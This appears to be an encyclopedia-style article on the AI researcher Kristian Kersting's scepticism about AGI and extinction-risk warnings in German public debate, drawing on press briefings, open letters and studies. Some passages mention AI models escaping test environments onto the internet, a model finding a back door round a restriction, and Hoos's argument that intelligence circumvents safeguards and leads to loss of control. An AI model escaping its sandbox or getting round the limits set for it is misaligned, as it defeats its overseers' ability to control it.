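# Kristian Kersting's rejection of AI extinction-risk warnings in German public debate

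## Who Kersting is and what he has said on record

Kristian Kersting (born 1973) is a German artificial intelligence (AI) researcher and a professor at the Technical University (TU) of Darmstadt, where he leads a machine-learning group. He co-directs hessian.AI, an AI research centre in the state of Hesse. In press briefings since late 2023, he has disputed ideas behind the warnings that machines more capable than people could cause human extinction. He thinks AI with the full range of human abilities is a long way off, and he worries that talk about it draws attention away from existing problems. He supports regulating AI and sees no sense in building a human-like general system. In August 2026 he called for a German AI safety institute.

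### Career and research

Kersting outlines his career on his university web page. He took his doctorate at Freiburg in 2006, spent the following year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and then led a research group at a Fraunhofer institute, part of Germany's large applied-research network. He held a junior professorship in Bonn, where he looked for patterns in agricultural data, and a post in Dortmund before moving to Darmstadt in 2017. He co-founded hessian.AI in 2020. CMBB, a brain-research centre in Hesse, describes hessian.AI in his curriculum vitae as a 39-million-euro centre spanning several universities. Since 2022 he has also headed a department at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. In 2019 he won the first German AI Prize, worth 100,000 euros.

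Much of his research tries to combine two ways of building AI that developed separately. A neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from examples by adjusting a huge number of numerical weights. A symbolic system works from rules and facts that people have written out. People can follow its reasoning, but somebody has to think of every rule first, and real life is full of exceptions. Kersting started from the symbolic side. In a 2006 book he attached probabilities to logical rules, so that a program could reason about individuals and the relations between them without treating each rule as certain. For instance, people who share a flat usually catch each other's colds, but not always. This field is called statistical relational AI. According to DFKI's *Kristian Kersting appointed AAAI Fellow*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an international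 society of AI researchers, honoured him for that work and for neurosymbolic learning, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

His specialism gives him a technical reason to think that people can steer these systems. The subject came up at a press briefing in August 2026 (machine-made transcript in Science Media Center Germany, *Große Sprachmodelle*, 2026). Jonas Geiping, who leads a research group on safe and efficient models in Tübingen, told journalists that developers cannot write rules one-to-one into a large language model, so they train it on many examples and hope that the behaviour carries over to new situations. Kersting did not fully agree. He pointed to his group's LlavaGuard, which checks the images in a dataset against a user's plain-language description of what counts as unsafe. He also mentioned work on monitoring how strongly individual neurons in a network respond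 and damping them when a logical rule calls for it.

He did not offer this as a general solution. Anne Lauscher, professor of trustworthy AI in Hamburg and the third expert at the briefing, agreed that such control works to a degree, but called the methods brittle and warned of unforeseen side effects. Kersting is therefore working on part of the safety problem himself. According to his PyCon DE speaker biography, *Kristian Kersting*, he also runs a laboratory for safe and transparent generative AI with the research arm of Aleph Alpha, a German AI company in which he is an investor.

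### Book and column

Kersting has long written for people outside his field. In 2019 he edited *Wie Maschinen lernen* ("How machines learn") with the computer scientist Christoph Lampert and the cognitive scientist Constantin Rothkopf. The book follows a character named Lisa through everyday situations to explain the basic methods of machine learning without complicated formulas, for readers who know no mathematics. Kersting presents it as a way to teach the public about AI's potential. His description of the book, which came out three years before ChatGPT, mentions neither superintelligence nor fear of AI.

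His page lists no later popular book of his own, but it does list *Ich weiß mehr! Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), a German lift-the-flap children's book by Alex Frith and Victoria Williams. He advised on the translation, so the book's views can hardly be attributed to him. It is described in the blurb as an overview of the possibilities and risks of AI, including the question of whether computers are cleverer than people today.

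He also had a regular column on AI in the newspaper *Welt* and its Sunday edition, *Welt am Sonntag*, which a European Space Agency speaker biography also mentions. He co-founded the KI-Klub, which brings AI researchers together with journalists, politicians and the public. He wants reporters to have someone they can call to ask privately whether a claim makes sense.

### AGI, superintelligence, alignment and extinction risk

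Kersting and his critics use several of the same terms, but they do not all mean the same thing by them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. This is close to the wording of Holger Hoos, an AI professor at RWTH Aachen, in Science Media Center Germany's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023), the edited transcript of an earlier briefing. Hoos thought people could agree on this definition. At the same briefing, Kersting used two others, a system that solves any task anyone can think up and a system that solves every task a human can solve, perhaps even the most capable human. He also counts physical skill, such as grasping an object or playing the cello, which Hoos's definition leaves out. Some of the disagreement about how far off AGI is comes from this difference.

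Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. When the moderator asked Kersting how it differs from AGI, he replied that one could imagine various gradations and did not elaborate.

Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers or users intend, and also the research on how to do so. In 2023 Marcus Liwicki of Luleå University of Technology in Sweden explained it to the journalists by describing the three-step plan of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In the first step, people tell a model which of its answers are better, or where it should hold back. In the second, AI helps people make better judgements. The third step automates the alignment research itself, and Liwicki warned that the system may drift away from human values once humans are no longer involved. Geiping gave a simpler example in 2026. If a user tells a model to solve a task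 without going on the internet, an aligned model stays off the internet even when it finds a back door. Jessica Heesen, an ethicist at Tübingen, distrusted the word "alignment". She said that values differ between cultures and people have to negotiate them, and that right-wing populists have human values too.

Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. In a common version of the worry, somebody builds AGI, it soon becomes superintelligent, alignment fails, and people can no longer correct or stop it. Anyone who doubts that AGI is coming disputes the first step. That doubt has little bearing on the later steps, and it doesn't apply to dangers that don't require AGI.

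### The two appeals of 2023

Two public appeals brought these ideas to a wide audience within ten weeks. The first, dated 22 March 2023, was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human existence. Its central request, quoted by Spies (2023) in *Tech Experts Are Calling for an AI Moratorium*, was that all AI labs "immediately pause for at least six months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Labs and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee.

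Elon Musk's signature made headlines, as in Perrigo's *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (2023). The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* also lists Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and leading AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Hoos, who later shared a panel with Kersting, signed as well, according to the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI now*. By 31 March the letter had more than 1,800 signatures. Four AI experts had also voiced concern after finding their own work cited in it, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023).

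The second appeal, a single sentence, came on 30 May 2023 from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit. Its signers wanted "the risk of extinction from AI" treated as a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signers. They included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

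Someone who criticizes the pause letter doesn't necessarily object to the CAIS statement, or vice versa. The pause letter made a specific demand, and anyone could check whether the labs met it. The CAIS statement explicitly named the risk of extinction but didn't say what anyone should do about it, so the head of an AI company could sign it and keep training models.

### The Science Media Center and its briefings

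Both of Kersting's dated appearances took place at the Science Media Center Germany (SMC), a non-profit that supplies journalists with scientists' assessments, mainly when new or disputed findings make headlines. The German association of science journalists initiated the SMC, with funding from the Klaus Tschira Foundation. It is separate from the British Science Media Centre.

A briefing is an online press conference that lasts about an hour. An SMC editor picks the topic, introduces three or four researchers and asks the first questions. Journalists then type in their questions, and in 2026 they could vote for the ones they most wanted answered. Afterwards the SMC publishes a recording and a transcript and invites journalists to use both.

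A briefing can shape coverage because reporters at many outlets get the same experts and the same quotable sentences on the same day, and a reporter with no AI researcher to call can still write an informed piece. The choice of panel therefore matters a good deal, though this does not show that any particular remark of Kersting's reached a newspaper. In 2023 he thanked the SMC for the platform and asked the journalists to look to America less and to talk more with researchers in Germany.

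### The dated record

The briefing of 1 December 2023 was held the day after the first anniversary of ChatGPT's release, and just after OpenAI had dismissed and reinstated Altman. There were also rumours about Q*, a supposed OpenAI breakthrough that the public knew only by name. The briefing of 25 August 2026 followed incidents in which AI models had got out of their test environments and onto the internet. The times in the table are minutes and seconds into each recording.

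| Date and time | Type of source | What Kersting said |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Dec 2023, 03:08 | Edited transcript | AGI does not exist, and he does not expect it in the foreseeable future. Discussing regulation now, and enacting it, is very sensible. |
| 1 Dec 2023, 16:17 | Edited transcript | He sees no sense in building an AGI system and believes that Germany's ban on cloning rules it out. What intelligence is strikes him as the better question. |
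| 1 Dec 2023, 20:24 | Edited transcript | "We can regulate, we should regulate." It surprised him that Musk asked for a six-month pause and had a system of his own six months later. |
| 1 Dec 2023, 32:06 | Edited transcript | He is unsure whether anyone would recognise AGI. Journalists have to work their way into AI as they would into physics. |
| 1 Dec 2023, 43:22 | Edited transcript | Since "all the letters", people discuss a possible AGI as if it mattered as much as climate change. He is a little afraid that this serves as a distraction. |
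| 1 Dec 2023, 48:27 | Edited transcript | The idea of AGI has roots in a utopia of moving humans into a new form of existence. Whoever discusses AGI should also ask who would be let in. |
| 1 Dec 2023, 55:38 | Edited transcript | He will not see AGI, in the grand sense, in his lifetime. Europe needs a place that builds open models in public hands. |
| 25 Aug 2026, 03:12 | Machine transcript | Language models can do considerable harm and considerable good. The debate needs neither euphoria nor alarmism. |
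| 25 Aug 2026, 20:13 | Machine transcript | He asks whether anyone has measured that the risk is really growing. |
| 25 Aug 2026, 25:22 | Machine transcript | Models have no motivation of their own, and people should not describe them as if they did. |
| 25 Aug 2026, 30:17 | Machine transcript | After a failed test, people should ask about the safety precautions. Germany talks far too much about risks alone. |
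| 25 Aug 2026, 48:28 | Machine transcript | Germany absolutely needs an AI safety institute of its own, as an independent body. |

The first transcript is more reliable than the second. SMC staff edited the first and marked their additions and cuts in square brackets. Software produced the second, and the SMC warns that it contains errors and does not guarantee its accuracy. In places it gives Geiping's name as "Galpin". The gist of Kersting's longer answers is clear enough, but an argument that depends on one exact word from August 2026 would be weak.

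Kersting's documented comments on the two appeals date from December 2023, eight months after the pause letter and six after the CAIS statement. By then Musk had his own AI system and OpenAI had been through its leadership crisis, and Kersting had both in mind when he spoke. His remarks don't show how he reacted to the appeals in the spring. He referred to the pause letter by mentioning Musk and otherwise spoke only of "all the letters". He did not mention the CAIS statement by name.

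Kersting does not mention human extinction in either briefing transcript. In 2023 he argues about AGI and public attention, and in 2026 about how people describe the behaviour of existing models. It is fair to infer from these positions that he is a critic of extinction warnings, but he does not say in either briefing how likely he thinks extinction is, or that the risk is zero.

Kersting explicitly supported AI rules in both 2023 and 2026. In 2023 he spoke of regulation in general terms. By August 2026 he was asking for a specific institution, citing Britain's as the example, and for a network of other German sites to supply any expertise its location lacked.

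## His arguments that AGI is distant, impossible or forbidden

At the December 2023 briefing, Kersting gave four reasons to doubt that AGI is coming or that building it would be legal. He said that he doesn't expect to live to see it, and that existing systems lack abilities ordinary people have. He also argued that a machine that solves every possible task is logically impossible, and that one that does everything a human can do would break Germany's ban on cloning. These arguments rely on different ideas of what AGI is, so if one fails, the others may still hold.

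### The forecast and the missing abilities

In his closing statement Kersting said that, on the very broad definition, he would not see AGI in his lifetime, and that he thought nobody would see it any time soon. He was about 50, so his forecast covers roughly the next three decades. His reason, given earlier in the hour, was that the tasks are far too difficult. He gave no probability. He did expect a great deal of progress short of AGI, and he granted that AI systems had already made leaps that researchers had not expected.

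This was an ordinary opinion at the time. Two of the other panellists, Hoos and Liwicki, also thought AGI was far away. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the academic literature on AI and human extinction and found several papers relying on an expert survey that put the chance of human-level AI at 50% by 2061, when Kersting would turn 88. Expectations have since moved earlier. In announcing its September 2026 panel in Berlin, *Transformative AI and AGI*, AIDAQ called the probability of AGI between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, "significant". But the organisers meant AI that matches people's cognitive performance, and Kersting required more than that.

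Kersting counts physical skills as part of AGI. He joked that ChatGPT, just a year old, still couldn't blow out a birthday candle. More seriously, he said that roboticists have great respect for the problem of gripping, and that a single system would have to manage both gripping and playing the cello, perhaps with a little extra training for each. People always laugh when he tells them that no system can bake a pizza, and he wishes they would think about it for longer. A factory line that makes frozen pizzas wouldn't meet his standard, since he wants one system that does all of these things. He also included social norms among the requirements, and found them much more interesting than mathematics. They are difficult because somebody has to decide what the perfect world would look like.

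This list of what AI lacked in 2023 is hard to fault, but it is much less clear that the missing items matter for extinction risk. In the briefing, a journalist asked Kersting whether an AI with no feeling in its fingertips could still be superior to people in many intellectual fields. He answered with definitions of AGI and did not return to the example. Ten minutes earlier, he had warned against defining AGI only by comparison with humans, because some systems might do things differently.

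People who worry about extinction tend to list different abilities. The philosopher Leonard Dung, whom Bareis and colleagues quote, thinks a dangerous system would have to beat humans in some strategically important areas, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and science, and be reasonably competent in many others. Dung does not list cooking, and a machine with the abilities he does list but no hands would fail Kersting's test for AGI. It could presumably still pay or persuade people to do the manual work.

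### Whether logic rules AGI out

Kersting used logic to argue that AGI is impossible under the broader of his two definitions, a system that solves any task anyone can think up. He reasoned that many questions have no single right answer, and that some statements are true or false even though we will never find the proof.

He named no theorem, but logicians have proved results of this kind since the 1930s. Kurt Gödel showed that if a set of axioms is consistent, covers ordinary arithmetic and could in principle be listed by a machine, then some statements about numbers can be neither proved nor refuted from it. Adding such a statement as a new axiom still leaves others that can be neither proved nor refuted.

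Alan Turing's version is closer to what Kersting needs, because it describes a definite task that no program can do. Suppose a program H could take any program and its input and correctly predict whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Then one could write a second program, D, that takes the text of a program, uses H to predict what that program would do with its own text as input, and does the opposite. If H predicts that the program stops, D runs forever, and if H predicts that it runs forever, D stops. When D is given its own text, whatever H predicts about D is wrong, so H cannot exist.

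So Kersting is right that no machine can meet the definition he started from, which requires solving every task, but people can't meet it either. Nobody has a general method for predicting which programs stop, and no proof settles people's disagreements about fairness. An AI system could have all of these limits and still be better than every human at the things humans do. Chess, which Kersting himself mentioned as an earlier supposed test of machine intelligence, is an example. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, although nobody has worked out whether White can force a win from the opening position.

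The worry about extinction depends on a system that outperforms people in enough of the areas that matter. *Defining dangerous AI (2025)*, a paper in *AI and Ethics*, goes further, arguing that the usual concept of AGI may be a poor way to identify dangerous systems. If that is correct, we would learn little about danger from a proof that AGI in the grand sense cannot exist.

Results about computability can also support warnings about AI risk. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) uses the same kind of reasoning as Turing to argue that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. This argument has the same weakness as Kersting's, since it concerns all possible programs and engineers only have to check the ones they build. Still, anyone who finds logical limits reassuring has reason to consider this one too.

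Kersting seems to have recognized the limits of his argument. He said that the utopia of AGI must fail *if* it includes the idea of finding the truth. He then turned to his more modest definition, which requires only what humans can do, and opposed AGI in that sense on legal rather than logical grounds.

### The cloning ban

Kersting argued that people in Germany are not allowed to pursue AGI as a goal, or at least not to achieve it, because Germany prohibits cloning and he sees no difference between cloning a human biologically and doing it with silicon circuits. He called this his premise and said he would be interested to hear what lawyers thought.

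The statute gives his argument little support, because it concerns human embryos and a computer program has no egg cell or genetic information. Section 6 of the Embryo Protection Act (*Gesetz zum Schutz von Embryonen*, 1990) sets a penalty of up to five years in prison or a fine for artificially creating a human embryo with the same genetic information as another embryo, a foetus, or a living or dead person. Section 8 defines an embryo as a fertilised human egg cell that is capable of development, or a cell taken from an embryo that could itself grow into an individual.

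Lawyers don't even agree that the Act covers every kind of biological cloning. DRZE's *Legal regulation of research cloning in Germany* explains that the dispute is over what counts as the "same" genetic information. In one technique, scientists move the nucleus of a body cell into a donor's egg. The egg's own DNA makes up about 0.01 to 0.02% of the genome, so on a strict reading the clone does not have the "same" genetic information as the person who supplied the body cell. Many legal authors prefer a looser reading that would cover this technique. Parliament last amended the Act in 2011 and did not change the cloning paragraph. Germany's constitution also bars courts from extending a criminal offence to new cases by analogy, which they would have to do to apply the Act to AI.

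Even without the statute, the ethical comparison with cloning has a problem, because a system with the full range of human abilities need not copy a particular individual, as cloning does. The comparison would fit better if somebody wanted to reproduce one person's brain in a computer.

A gentler version of the idea appeared two years later in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a briefing paper from a German network of AI experts. The paper lists Kersting as one of three experts behind it. Its editors ask whether cloning bans or similar protections from bioethics could apply to an AGI that had moral claims of its own, and they leave the question open. Their question is about protecting the AGI, while Kersting's original point was about whether anyone may build it.

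Even a clear ban wouldn't show that AGI is impossible, because legislators mostly prohibit things that somebody might do. Nor does German criminal law stop a laboratory in San Francisco. Kersting didn't claim otherwise, and used the cloning argument to say what he thinks people should leave alone.

### Hoos's case for a ban

Hoos also wanted to leave AGI alone, and was blunter than Kersting, telling the journalists that research aimed at creating it should be banned outright. He agreed with Kersting that AGI was nowhere near, but argued that society is not ready to handle it responsibly, however close or distant it may be, and should set limits before a sudden leap.

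Hoos also used cloning as his model. Kersting thought the existing ban already applied, but Hoos wanted a new one that would work as the cloning ban does in practice, where nobody in Germany can get funding to clone humans and no public institution would employ a person to do it.

Some of Hoos's reasons concerned work and inequality rather than machines escaping human control. He asked how many people would still work in Elon Musk's factories if Musk had a robot that could do every job there. He expected inequality to become much worse. He also doubted that people would be happy lying on the beach all day, because so much of their sense of purpose comes from being useful.

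Hoos made a separate argument about control, which he insisted was technological and not speculative. If somebody reached AGI, he saw no reason why progress should stop there and thought it would probably continue very quickly. The developers would build in safeguards, but he argued that intelligence is good at getting round them, and he thought Hollywood had for once portrayed this fairly well. At that point he would be seriously worried about losing control. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, is devoted to the path from human-level AI to superintelligence.

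The claim about speed is probably the weakest part of the argument. David Thorstad, one of the few sceptics in the literature that Bareis and colleagues reviewed, argues that predictions of runaway growth ignore slowing hardware progress, falling research productivity and physical limits. He thinks such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But he is disputing a very strong claim, that machines will come to exceed humans by as much as humans exceed mice. Hoos's argument requires only a system moderately better than its supervisors at finding holes in their safeguards. Slow progress could also produce such a system, though people would then have more time to notice and react.

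The ban also has practical difficulties. At a later Science Media Center Germany briefing, *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025), Hoos said that even the people who train large language models usually don't know exactly what the finished systems can do. If so, a developer could get uncomfortably close to AGI without declaring it as the aim, and it's not obvious how a ban on research "aimed at" AGI would cover that. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell described a rule under which AGI may exist only once it is clear how to make it safe, in a way that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. He would make companies prove that their systems are safe and beneficial, but he admitted that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aeroplane.

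Kersting and Hoos largely agree on what to build. Neither sees any point in an AGI system, and both doubt the value of building every ability into one machine when specialised tools may work better. Kersting is more relaxed about AGI as an idea, and finds it exciting as a utopian goal because it makes people ask what intelligence is. He thinks the answers could help psychiatry, psychology and economics. The two differ mainly over whether loss of control is worth worrying about while AGI is still far off. Hoos thought it was, although he agreed with Kersting that more urgent problems, such as climate change, should come first in public debate.

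### The forecast against the AI of late 2026

Three years can't settle a forecast about a lifetime, but events in that time can cast doubt on parts of it, and the most dramatic news has been in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, and a committee of outside experts accepted the proof, according to Dan Kagan-Kans (November 2026) in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem related to P ≠ NP and open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

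These proofs do not refute what Kersting said in 2023. When he was asked that year about AI that could solve equations, he compared it to chess, which had seemed the great test of intelligence until machines mastered it. He called mathematics great and exciting but said that, for him, it wasn't the essential thing. He can therefore fairly say that he did not change his standard after the proofs appeared.

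A later statement of his has held up less well. In September 2025 he wrote for Plattform Lernende Systeme that AI systems lack common sense, do not think logically and fail when faced with something new. The last two claims are difficult to reconcile with AI proofs of statements that no human had managed to prove. The same is true of Hoos's statement to journalists in August 2025 that GPT-5 was still very bad at logical reasoning compared with people.

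Kersting's other claim in that statement, that making models bigger will not by itself lead to AGI, holds up better. His alternative, which he researches, is to combine neural networks with explicit rules. The VP ≠ VNP proofs come with versions for Lean, a rule-based program that checks each step, although checking a proof is different from finding one. In TU Darmstadt's *A sports car at half price* (2025), Kersting said that progress had seemed to stall in 2024, when more data and computing power brought hardly any noticeable improvement, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 revived it by learning through trial and reward.

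The Remote Labor Index is more relevant to his reason for the forecast, which is that the tasks are far too difficult. It tests AI systems on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), which introduced the test, reported 2.5% for the best system. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The best system still falls short on most of the projects, but a sixteenfold rise in about a year would be surprising if the tasks were going to stay out of reach for decades.

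All of this is work that someone can do at a computer, so it doesn't affect the pizza example. In 2023 Hoos had proposed driving as a test for the physical world, and Kersting called it a nice example. Hoos reasoned that any AGI should be able to do what a 17-year-old can, and said the experiments in San Francisco were looking worse and worse. Waymo has since carried paying passengers there and in other American cities without a driver. Its cars keep to areas the company has prepared for, which a 17-year-old doesn't need, so Hoos could say that they have passed only part of his test. Household robots have also improved. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed one tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, though it still made mistakes and was some way from being able to play the cello.

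Kersting does not play down the change. "AI systems no longer just talk, they act," he wrote in *Huge opportunities and real challenges* (Kersting, 2026). His example is a program that finds a hotel bill and submits it, which he describes as a dream from 1959 come true. He gave no new date for AGI. His 2023 forecast, "not in my lifetime", could still turn out right under his own definition, which includes hands and social norms. But it looks much harder to defend than it did then if AGI requires only the range of human intellectual abilities, as in Hoos's definition.

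### What a review of 81 papers found

One possible reply is that benchmark scores mislead because people draw conclusions about intelligence in general from performance on particular tasks. Bareis and colleagues make this complaint, among others, about academic writing on AI and extinction. Their review is the most systematic German support for Kersting's suspicion that the whole debate rests on vague concepts. According to ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, the federal research ministry funded the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology project that produced the review.

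The researchers searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024, using terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They got 233 results, of which 45 were duplicates. After reading the abstracts of the other 188, they kept 110 papers, then dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria. At least two of the three authors read each of the remaining 81. They wanted to know how the papers defined AI, handled time and probability, and discussed the money, chips, data and politics that any advanced AI would depend on.

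The reviewers found that a considerable share of the papers brought in consciousness, sentience or autonomy without showing how a machine would acquire them. Authors moved from AI to AGI and defined AGI so poorly that the reviewers call it a mindset more than a theory. Numerical estimates were common. One paper gave a 5% probability of AGI within the next few years, and another suggested that language models could help reduce the likelihood of catastrophe to about 0.05%. The reviewers think such figures make guesses look precise. Almost no paper discussed the material conditions. The reviewers conclude that these futures are speculative "wishful worries" that policymakers should not prioritize.

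The criticism of the probabilities seems fair, as does the point about definitions, which Kersting has also made. The step from these criticisms to the conclusion is less convincing. The reviewers examined how people argue for extinction risk, but poor arguments for a claim don't make it false. A policymaker also has to consider the best arguments, which may not be in the sample. The reviewers note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, and acknowledge that their two databases do not cover every scientific view. They use expressions such as "many" and "a considerable proportion" instead of reporting how many of the 81 papers make each mistake, so a reader can't tell how typical the worst examples are. The search ended in September 2024, so the sample contains no papers on the systems of 2025 and 2026.

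## His claim that extinction warnings distract from present problems

Bareis and colleagues want policymakers to stop prioritizing extinction scenarios. At Science Media Center Germany's December 2023 briefing, Kersting had made a similar complaint about public debate. He said he was a little afraid that "we" were increasingly putting a possible AGI on a par with climate change in order to distract, or to throw *Nebelkerzen* (smoke grenades).

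Kersting was making two claims. The first is that people who are busy with a hypothetical AGI have less time for problems that already exist. The second, implied by his image of a smoke grenade, is that someone is creating the distraction on purpose. Either claim could be true without the other, since a sincere warning can crowd out a more urgent topic and a cynical one may have no effect. Kersting didn't say who was responsible, and he added that he was partly playing devil's advocate, so he was expressing a worry more than making an accusation.

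Many people shared this worry. In April 2023, the Technical University of Munich published an interview that included the objection that the pause letter raised the spectre of AGI and so distracted from a nuanced discussion of technologies then coming onto the market (TUM 2023). The journal *Nature* ran an editorial against "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how to assess risks in public, discusses the editorial at length.

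The Science Media Center thought the debate had moved on by December. Its moderator, Bastian Zimmermann, opened the briefing by listing problems that critics had said the letters were hiding, such as biased systems, poor conditions for the people who label training data, and the market power of a few companies. He said these problems were still unsolved and some had got worse. But the centre thought journalists could now discuss AGI without having to reproach themselves for hiding anything else.

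### The asteroid exchange

Hoos defended his proposed ban on AGI research by comparing AGI to asteroid impacts. He said people shouldn't wait to take impacts seriously until somebody has spotted an asteroid that will hit in three years, and he thought the same caution made sense for AGI.

Kersting agreed that people have to think about asteroids, but he objected that they were now discussing AGI on a level with climate change, which nobody does with asteroid impacts. He said he would rather work on current problems than discuss what happens when an AGI arrives on Earth by asteroid. He named three conferences where researchers work on current problems, including FAccT, which is devoted to fairness, accountability and transparency.

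A few minutes later Hoos said he agreed completely with Kersting's ranking of the problems. In his view, worrying about asteroids is no excuse for neglecting climate change, and the harm people can do with existing AI is much more urgent than AGI. His example was the 2024 elections, in which he had heard that two billion people would vote. Generative AI could for the first time help to manipulate voters on a large scale. He allowed that one might argue on philosophical grounds that the probability of AGI is zero, which nobody believes about asteroids. Still, he was glad that NASA has people working on asteroids. He also thought it legitimate, useful and wise for some AI researchers to work on the risks of AGI, as long as they didn't dominate the public debate.

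The two men therefore disagreed less than the tone of the exchange suggests. At the start of the hour Kersting had said that people could already work on the question "what if?", and he never said that nobody should study the risk. They still disagreed about whether the danger justifies a ban now, and neither said how many researchers or how much news coverage the risk should get. Nobody checked Kersting's premise that AGI had caught up with climate change in public debate. The CAIS statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war and doesn't mention the climate.

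The asteroid comparison is also weaker than either of them suggested. Astronomers can use craters and counts of objects in nearby orbits to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but there is no such record for AGI. On the other hand, the danger from AI, unlike that from asteroids, depends on what companies decide to do. Early attention could therefore prevent it as well as prepare people for it, as with climate change.

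### Experiments with 10,800 people

The claim about attention is partly testable. If extinction warnings distract people, those who have just read some should worry less about the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

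One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would not differ between groups. Across the three studies, Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened.

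The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, readers rated AI's capability to cause existential risks 0.28 points higher than the control group in the first study and 0.25 points higher in the third. They didn't become consistently less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the first study they rated AI's capability to cause such immediate harms 0.18 points higher, the opposite of what we would expect if Kersting were right. In all groups of the third study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

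One result favoured Kersting's claim: in the second study, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the chance that some of their many hypotheses would look true by luck, the drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.051). The larger third study found a rise of 0.11 points. Its published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so it would probably have detected a drop as large as the earlier one.

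This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people dismiss present problems. Hoes put it carefully in a University of Zurich news release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

But the experiments differ from the situation Kersting described. He compared AGI with climate change, while the published results concern only AI's own risks and benefits. Participants could also give every danger a ten, whereas newspaper editors have limited space and ministers have limited time. No Germans took part, and each person read a handful of headlines once, after a year in which even the control group had probably seen plenty of news about extinction risk.

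Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that want the public to take more interest in AI governance, argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting mobilisation. They say that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. That supports Kersting's preference for talking about present problems, but it also makes the distraction seem less serious, because if extinction warnings don't hold people's attention for long, they can't be taking much of it away from other things.

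### Politicians and research money

Politicians did take up extinction risk. *Big bang, low bar* mentions discussions in the White House and Downing Street, and at the President's lectern in the European Parliament, before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Yet the EU's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on a month later, mostly regulates present uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. The American executive order of October 2023 also covered discrimination, fraud and privacy. Perhaps both would have done more about these problems if nobody had mentioned extinction, but politicians were clearly still addressing present harms.

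The organisers of the CAIS statement didn't ask anyone to set aside present problems. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) calls it crucial to address the harm AI is already doing. NPR (2023) reported that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told critics that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be as reckless to look only at present harms as to ignore them. The warnings could still distract from those harms, even if the organisers didn't intend it.

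It's doubtful that extinction warnings got enough attention in Germany to distract people from present problems. Reinhard Heil, who co-wrote the review of 81 papers, interviewed the writer Karl von Wendt for the technology-assessment journal *TATuP* (*Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?*, 2024). Von Wendt complained that hardly anyone in Germany took the existential risk seriously, whereas it was already high on the political agenda in the United States and Britain. Heil objected that the German Ethics Council and others had studied AI risks intensively, but he agreed that uncontrollable AI got less attention than other risks. The two men are on opposite sides of the argument, but neither suggests that AGI gets as much attention in Germany as climate change.

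The federal research ministry's grant to the Karlsruhe project paid for criticism of extinction warnings. The ITAS list of the project's talks includes one called "Hyping Up AI Beyond Human Controllability?" One project can't show whether such warnings drew research money away from present problems. A proper test would compare German grants for work on bias, privacy or labour before and after 2023.

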